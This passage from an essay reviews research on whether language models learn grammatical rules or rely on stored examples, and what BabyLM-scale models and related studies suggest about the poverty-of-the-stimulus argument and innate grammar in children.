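Hu and colleagues could test whether examples mattered by removing them and retraining the model, but doing this for every document would take far too much computation with a large model. Influence estimation avoids retraining by calculating how an answer would change if a document counted slightly more in training. Dai and colleagues used this method for sentence patterns.

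Ruis and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used this method to compare factual questions with simple mathematical ones. The models' answers to different factual questions depended on different documents, and the most influential ones often contained the answer. For mathematical questions of the same type, a document tended to have a similar influence whatever the numbers were. Many of the most influential documents showed how to work out the answer, with a formula or code, but most did not contain the answer itself.

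This suggests that the models had learned a method that applies to many questions, but it does not show what the method is. The same documents could also have helped the models learn many narrow heuristics. The estimates are also approximate, and Ruis and colleagues could examine only a sample of the training text.

Grammar looks more like these mathematical questions than the factual ones, because the sentences Dai and colleagues found most influential resembled the tests mainly in structure. However, different sentences mattered for different patterns.

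### What would count as a rule or an exemplar?

Inside a network, a rule would be a single mechanism that works equally well whatever word fills the slot. Researchers could show that such a mechanism exists by finding it with some words and getting the same effect with others, including rare ones. If the network relied on stored examples, each answer would depend on particular training items. Removing those items from the training data should change the answer much more than removing others, and different answers should depend on different items.

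Both standards can apply even if, as Houghton and Kapatsinski argue, a network mixes rules and examples in its weights, because neither standard requires separate stores for them. The standards are also not opposites, since any learner needs examples, and a network might need a particular kind to learn a procedure that it then applies to everything.

| Behaviour | One mechanism, whatever the word? | Reliance on particular training items? |
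|---|---|---|
| Singular and plural agreement | Largely, and partly across languages | Not tested in these studies |
| Questions, relative clauses and similar structures | Shared, but weaker between "who" and "what" | On structurally similar sentences |
| "Any" and "ever" | No single mechanism found | On examples of the same context, at least for "only" |
| Addition in GPT-2 | No sign of one | Yes, on nearby sums |
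| Arithmetic in Llama 3 | No, many narrow heuristics | Not tested |
| Factual answers | Not tested | Yes, often on documents with the answer |

Addition in GPT-2 clearly meets the standard for exemplars, and the factual answers probably do. Nothing in the table fully meets the standard for a rule. Agreement comes closest, but these studies did not test whether the mechanism is as strong for rare nouns as for common ones. The case for a rule would be much stronger if the direction for "plural" controlled the verb just as well after a noun that had appeared only a few times in the training data, and always in the singular.

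## Can grammar be learned from what children hear without being innate?

A language model starts with random weights, so if researchers were to find a complete rule for agreement inside one, the model would have to have learned it from text. That would not settle whether children need innate grammar. The argument from the poverty of the stimulus is about what a learner can work out from the language a child hears, and the models that handle grammar best were trained on far more language than that.

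### How much do children hear, and how much do models read?

*A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, by Xiulin Yang and colleagues, cites three studies whose estimates of how many words children have heard by age five range from 6 million to 60 million. By age 13, children have probably heard fewer than 100 million, according to *BabyLM's First Constructions* (Rozner, Weissweiler and Shain, 2025). RoBERTa, a 2019 model similar to BERT, learned from about 30 billion words, and current large models learn from trillions. A child who hears 30 million words every five years would need more than 150,000 years to hear one trillion.

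The BabyLM Challenge began in 2023 to try to narrow this gap. Contestants train a model on at most 10 million words in one division and at most 100 million in another. The organisers hope to find more efficient ways to train models and to learn what allows people to acquire language from so little input.

Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs*, compared some of the best entries. One common test, BLiMP, has 67,000 pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Individual people choose the expected sentence nearly 90% of the time. GPT-BERT, the 2024 winner, scored 81% when trained on 10 million words and 86% when trained on 100 million, compared with 75% for a plain GPT-2 trained on 100 million.

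So a network with no built-in grammar can learn a good deal of English grammar from about as many words as a child hears. But the contest limits only the number of words, not their source. Only about a tenth of GPT-BERT's training text was child-directed speech. A third came from educational web pages, and another third came from Cosmopedia, a collection of textbook-like passages generated by another language model, which was trained on vastly more words than any child hears.

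Models also read the same text several times. A model that goes through 100 million words ten times has processed a billion. The organisers have compared this to people learning from their memories of past conversations. Bazin and colleagues object that the organisers don't justify the comparison. It also seems generous, since people soon forget the exact wording of most sentences.

### Four patterns that children supposedly cannot learn

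BLiMP mostly tests common patterns. Xiulin Yang and colleagues built a test around four that generative linguists have used to argue for innate grammar:

| Pattern | Grammatical | Ungrammatical |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-no questions | "Can the man the boy did see explain?" | "Did the man the boy see can explain?" |
| Islands | "Who did he trust after seeing Jack?" | "Who did he trust Jack after seeing?" |
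| Binding | "The boy said the girl likes herself." | "The boy said the girl likes himself." |
| "Wanna" | "When do you wanna laugh?" | "Who do you wanna laugh?" |

Linguists call a phrase like "after seeing Jack" an island because a question word cannot move out of it. "Who do you wanna laugh?" is wrong because the word for the person who laughs goes between "want" and "to," as in "You want Jo to laugh."

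The researchers trained small transformers on 10, 30 and 50 million words, about three quarters of them from conversations and film subtitles, after removing every sentence that would directly show a learner the right pattern. They trained another model on 100 million words with nothing removed. For comparison, they trained a program that only counts sequences of up to five words. Guessing would score 50%.

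| Pattern | Transformer, 10 million words | Transformer, 50 million | Transformer, 100 million, nothing removed | Counting program, 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-no questions | 56% | 54% | 52% | 61% |
| Islands | 68% | 72% | 82% | 58% |
| Binding | 53% | 65% | 73% | 45% |
| "Wanna" | 78% | 85% | 92% | 77% |

The transformers scored above chance on all four patterns after only 10 million words. Xiulin Yang and colleagues conclude that they had learned something about the hierarchical structure of English from indirect evidence. But the counting program, which cannot represent structure, did as well as the transformer on "wanna" and better on questions. A model could also pass the "wanna" item in the table just because "when" goes better with "laugh" than "who" does. The evidence that the transformers learned structure therefore comes mainly from islands and, when they were trained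 on more text, from binding.

The transformers did worst on yes-no questions, which are Chomsky's example, and training them on more text did not help. The original GPT-2, trained on 40 gigabytes of text, scored 79% on questions, and GPT-5.4 scored over 90% on every part of the test. Networks can learn this pattern, but these transformers did not learn it from the amount of language a child hears.

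Children seem to need less language than transformers do to make similar gains. In one experiment, children got 58% of binding items right soon after turning four and 89% at six. The transformers improved by 20 points on binding when their training text grew by 90 million words, which is more than a child hears in those two years. In another experiment, children correctly produced 38% of complex questions before about four and a half and 80% after that age. Xiulin Yang and colleagues warn that the tests for children and models are too different for a direct comparison. Six-year-olds also have better memories than four-year-olds and can concentrate for longer, so they may improve for reasons other than hearing more English.

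Putting the direct examples back into the text at their natural rate made no consistent difference. Linguists have argued for decades about whether children hear enough of these sentences. For islands and binding, the models' results suggest that it may not matter much. The results are weaker evidence about questions, because the models hardly learned those with or without direct examples.

### Does it help to build something in?

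Xiulin Yang and colleagues also tried giving transformers a head start, in three different ways, before or during training on 10 million words:

1. Some models practised on strings of nested brackets before they saw any English. This might lead them to expect units within units.
2. For other models, an automatic parser analysed each training sentence, and the training procedure pushed the attention heads towards words that belong together grammatically.
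3. The last group had a simulated short memory. A penalty made distant words harder to use at first, and it shrank by 40% with each pass through the text. After ten passes it was 0.6¹⁰, or less than 1%, of its original size.

The parser helped most on BLiMP and other broad tests of grammar, followed by the short memory. On the four patterns in the table, the gains were smaller and less consistent. The parser helped with questions and binding, while brackets and short memory together helped with islands.

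This result suggests that a simple preference for structure does not close the gap between models and children. It does not show that innate grammar would fail to help, because none of the three methods is much like universal grammar. Nested brackets contain no information about auxiliaries or pronouns, and the parser gives the model the structure of particular English sentences, which no child could know from birth.

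### A stricter test of islands

Networks trained on large amounts of text have shown some knowledge of islands since at least *What do RNN Language Models Learn about Filler-Gap Dependencies?* (2018), although the two LSTMs in that study each missed some types. Chang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, tested whether GPT-2 could learn about islands from the BabyLM training sets. They compared four versions of each sentence:

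- "I know that the lion devoured a gazelle at sunrise."
- "I know what the lion devoured a gazelle at sunrise."
- "I know that the lion devoured at sunrise."
- "I know what the lion devoured at sunrise."

Only the first and last are grammatical. For each version, the researchers measured surprisal, which is −log₂ of the probability a model gives to a word. A word with a probability of one in eight has a surprisal of 3 bits. They then calculated this score:

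score = (extra surprisal that "what" causes when there is no gap) − (extra surprisal that "what" causes when there is a gap)

Suppose "what" makes "a gazelle" 2 bits more surprising, but makes "at sunrise" 3 bits less surprising when "at sunrise" comes straight after "devoured." The score is 2 − (−3) = 5, so the model has linked "what" to the gap. If the gap is inside an island, the score should fall, because "what" cannot be linked to a gap there.

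The model trained on 10 million words did not reliably link question words to gaps in any of the constructions. GPT-2 trained on 100 million words learned the link for simple objects. It also blocked the link into clauses that begin with "whether," which are one type of island (a phrase that grammar does not allow such links into), but only when the researchers averaged surprisal over the whole clause. It did not block the link into islands like "after the mayor gave ___."

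These results look much worse than the 68% that Xiulin Yang and colleagues found for islands with 10 million words, probably because the tests differ. "Who did he trust Jack after seeing?" ends in "seeing," and a model might score it lower for that reason alone. Comparing four versions of a sentence removes most such biases. But Chang and colleagues had only 20 sets of sentences per construction, so they could easily have missed a weak effect.

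Chang and colleagues also tested whether the models simply needed more examples. They added 100 sentences with clauses like "after the mayor gave the speech" to each training set and retrained the models. Neither model fully learned the constraint, and they took this as a sign that people have innate biases that statistical learners lack. The experiment cannot support that conclusion. The training sets already contained 4,145 and 20,115 such clauses, so the additions increased the number by only about 2% and 0.5%, and none of the new sentences contained a question word linked to a gap. Even so, the larger model did slightly better. Chang and colleagues say in their conclusion that the wider question remains open.

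Desai and Nair draw a similar lesson from their own experiment on displaced phrases. They argue that models of acquisition need language-specific biases, because language models need far more data than people do. But children's richer input could explain this difference instead. Desai and Nair point out that their model learned only from text, while children also have the sound of speech, their other senses and people to interact with.

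### What does child-directed speech contribute?

Usage-based researchers think that the way caregivers talk helps children learn grammar. If so, a model might learn more from child-directed speech than from other text. Bunzeck, Duran and Zarrieß (2025), in *Do Construction Distributions Shape Formal Language Learning In German BabyLMs?*, made three German training sets of 5 million words each. They drew the sentences for all three from the same mixture of sources, to keep the topics and vocabulary similar, and varied the types of sentence:

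| Type of sentence | Set like child-directed speech | Mixed set | Set like books |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fragments without a verb | 25% | 16.5% | 8% |
| Questions | 30% | 18% | 6% |
| Sentences with two or more main verbs | 10% | 35.5% | 61% |

The differences in what the models learned were small. The book-like set was somewhat better for learning grammar, and the set that resembled child-directed speech was better for learning words. Models began to learn after about the same amount of text from either set.

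This seems hard to reconcile with usage-based theory. *Definition and History of Constructivism* describes a close match between the structures children use and those they hear, even across varieties of one language, such as British and American English. However, Bunzeck and colleagues tested which of two sentences a model preferred, not what it would produce. A model trained on few complex sentences might pick out a grammatical one but rarely produce one. The study also varied broad types of sentence, while Tomasello's claim is about particular openings such as "Where's the ___?" A better test of that claim would keep the number of questions constant and change how often they begin with the same words.

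Padovani, Jumelet and colleagues (2026), in *Is Child-Directed Language Optimized for Word Learning?*, trained GPT-2 models on four datasets of 10 million tokens each: child-directed speech, conversations between adults, Wikipedia, and other written English. The models then had to choose the right verb in sentences such as "You can sit out here by me on the other stool," where the wrong version had "try" instead of "sit."

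Models trained on child-directed speech were right 93% of the time. Shuffling the words in every training sentence lowered their accuracy by 13 points. The drop was one to three points larger for models trained on written text, but about the same for those trained on adult conversation. Any advantage of child-directed speech therefore seems to be shared by conversation in general. In all four cases, shuffling lowered accuracy more than replacing the words around the verb with others of the same type, so the models were using sentence structure to learn about verbs.

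After one pass through the child-directed speech, the models chose the right verb almost 80% of the time but were still below 60% on agreement. Padovani and colleagues describe this as learning meaning before syntax. Small models learned the grammar of "let alone" long before its meaning, which looks like the opposite order, but the two tests of meaning differ. A model can choose "sit" over "try" just because "sit" often occurs near words like "stool," while understanding "let alone" requires comparing two situations.

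Rozner and colleagues tested eight BabyLM models on less common constructions by hiding a word and measuring how much probability each model gave it. GPT-BERT, trained on up to 100 million words, gave an average of 81% to the correct noun in phrases like "day upon day," even when the phrase was not in its training text. It could hardly have memorised phrases it had not seen, so it must have learned that the two nouns should match. With 10 million words, GPT-BERT gave the correct noun only 18%. Another model with the 100-million-word limit gave it 0.2%, so the model's design and the choice of training text matter a great deal.

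GPT-BERT also learned "let alone" much better than "much less," although "much less" was nearly twice as common in its training text. Most uses of "much less" were in sentences like "John worked much less than Mary," and only about 100 of the 765 meant the same as "let alone." This fits usage-based theory, in which a learner has to hear a form used for a consistent purpose. The result is not evidence about caregivers' speech, because most of GPT-BERT's training text came from other sources.

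None of these experiments found that child-directed speech is especially good for learning grammar. But the experiments leave out an important part of Tomasello's explanation, because a child who hears "Where's the ball?" can see that the ball is missing, while a model has only the words.

### What a text-only learner lacks

In Tomasello's theory, intention-reading depends on shared attention, in which a child and an adult attend to the same thing and each knows the other is doing so. Vrije Universiteit Brussel describes work by Katrien Beuls and Paul Van Eecke that contrasts children, who interpret the intentions of the people they talk to, with language models, which observe huge amounts of text. Zettersten, Foushee and Goddu (2025) say that infants are also active learners from the beginning. A baby can point at something to find out its name, while a model in training can't choose which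 sentence it gets next.

Tomasello (2025), in *How to make artificial agents more like natural agents*, suggests that AI researchers could learn from how agency evolved in animals. In his account, humans went on to form "shared agencies" and use language to coordinate them. The argument is about AI models in general, not how they learn grammar, but it fits his older objection to networks that learn only from the distribution of words.

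Xiulin Yang and colleagues defend the use of text by pointing out that blind children learn language without sight. But blind children still have people who talk with them about what they are touching, hearing or asking for, and nobody could ethically test whether a child can learn language without such conversation.

Transcripts of conversations do not seem to be an adequate substitute for taking part in conversation. *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM* (2025) reports that neither training on dialogue nor reinforcement learning inspired by child development produced a communicative model. A transcript records what two people said, but a model trained on it does not take part in their conversation and has no goal in it.

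Tomasello could therefore accept every failure of the small models without giving up his theory, since they lack half of what he thinks children use. This also makes the models' successes more impressive. If a network can learn something about islands by pattern-finding alone, a child who also understands what people mean may need less innate grammar than Chomsky supposes.

### What linguists make of the models

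In 2023 the psychologist Steven Piantadosi argued that language models refute Chomsky's approach to language. Nobody builds principles of grammar into them, yet they write fluent text, which programs based on generative grammar never did. The linguist Daniel Everett told an interviewer that ChatGPT had falsified "in the starkest terms" the claim that learning a language requires innate principles.

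Chomsky replied on chomsky.info (2023) that neither claim showed any familiarity with research on language acquisition, because very young children already have a rich command of basic principles. The weak point in Everett's argument is that ChatGPT needed "massive data," as he mentioned, while a toddler learns from less. Chomsky's reply does not settle the matter either, since early knowledge need not be innate.

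Chomsky has also objected that language models would learn an impossible language, one that no child could acquire, as easily as a real one. In 2024 Julie Kallini and colleagues tested this by training GPT-2 on versions of English with unnatural rules, such as shuffled word order. The model learned ordinary English more easily. Language models seem to have some bias towards natural languages, even though nobody designed them to have it.

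The usage-based linguists Ambridge and Blything made a more specific case than Piantadosi in 2024, arguing that large models are better than linguists at explaining why we can say "Someone rolled the ball" but not "Someone laughed the man." A model's probabilities closely matched people's ratings of such sentences, while most theories stated in words make no exact predictions. This is an advantage, but predicting the ratings does not by itself explain them. Researchers still had to change models' training text to find out whether entrenchment or pre-emption was responsible.

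In 2025, Richard Futrell and Kyle Mahowald described language models as "a proof of concept for gradient, usage-based theories of language." The models learn from the statistics of use, and their judgments come in degrees. Weissweiler and colleagues, who include Mahowald and Goldberg, go further and deny that natural languages are based on algebraic rules at all. A rule that combines "green" with a noun should pick out things that are green, but green tea is more yellow than green, and a green light is permission to go ahead. "The boy is depressed" and "The boy is not depressed" contradict each other under a rule of logic, but a listener who hears both from the same person may conclude that the boy is sad but not clinically depressed.

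These examples are convincing for meaning but less so for word order, because no context or familiar phrase makes "Is the man who tall is in the room?" acceptable. Even if grammar consisted entirely of flexible constructions, children might still have innate biases that help them learn those constructions.

In *Not-So-Strange Love*, McCoy (2026) accepts that ordinary language models give usage-based theories some support, but argues that networks can embody generative theories just as well. He and his colleagues showed this with a theory from generative linguistics that defines which syllable patterns a language can have. They generated many artificial languages that fit the theory and trained a network to learn them one after another. This training gave the network starting weights that made such languages easy to learn, which McCoy compares to having a version of universal grammar.

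The network could then learn a new language's syllable patterns from 100 examples, while an ordinary network needed 20,000. It also handled words longer than any it had been trained on. It could still learn languages that are impossible under the theory, but only with far more data. McCoy suggests that such a network may combine generative and usage-based ideas, or that it may be gradual in its detailed workings and still follow a strict theory when described more abstractly.

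This is a strong argument against treating every successful network as evidence for usage-based theory. It does not show that children have such biases, because the researchers chose the theory and trained the network to fit it. McCoy also raises the possibility that existing language models have acquired structural biases that nobody intended, from their design or from computer code in their training text. If so, it would be hard to say which side their success supports.

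The most sceptical view is that we can learn little about people from language models. *The limitations of large language models for understanding human language and cognition* (2023) argues that what models do resembles human language only on the surface, because they do it in a different way. This is a good reason not to treat a model as if it were a small child, but it matters less to whether learning without innate grammar is possible at all.

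### What an existence proof can establish

An existence proof could refute the argument from the poverty of the stimulus with a single example of a learner that starts with no knowledge specific to language, receives no better evidence than a child does, and ends up knowing what children know. One example would be enough because the argument, as Xiulin Yang and colleagues set it out, relies on its being "not obvious" how a general learning procedure could find the right grammar, and such a learner would provide a procedure that does.

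Large models mostly meet the first and third conditions but not the second, because they are trained on too much text. BabyLM models come closer to meeting the second but fail the third. Bazin and colleagues are therefore right that language models have not yet refuted Chomsky's argument, and that they have not shown universal grammar to be necessary either. Large models do refute the stronger claim that general learning could never find these patterns in ordinary sentences, no matter how many it was given.

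The failures of small models are weaker evidence than the successes of large ones, because a single success proves that a task is possible, while a failure may only mean that the model had the wrong design. With the same limit of 100 million words, GPT-BERT and a plain GPT-2 differ by 11 points on BLiMP, and someone may find a better method next year.

Researchers can also use a model as a record of which words go together in English, rather than as a learner. Rozner, Weissweiler and colleagues (2025) do this with RoBERTa in *Constructions are Revealed in Word Distributions*. They looked at sentences like "It was so big that it fell over," where the first part causes the second, and "I was so happy that I was freed," where the second causes the first. The probability RoBERTa gave to "so" was enough to identify the first kind in 98% of cases. Word patterns therefore contain this information,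 although a child may not hear enough sentences to extract it, or may not need to.

Even a model that met all three conditions would show only that children could learn language without innate grammar. To show that they actually do, researchers would need a model that makes the same mistakes as children, such as "Don't giggle me," with the same verbs and after a similar amount of experience. They would also need to test its predictions on children, for instance by playing toddlers the sentences that the model learns most from and checking whether they then use a new verb more freely.
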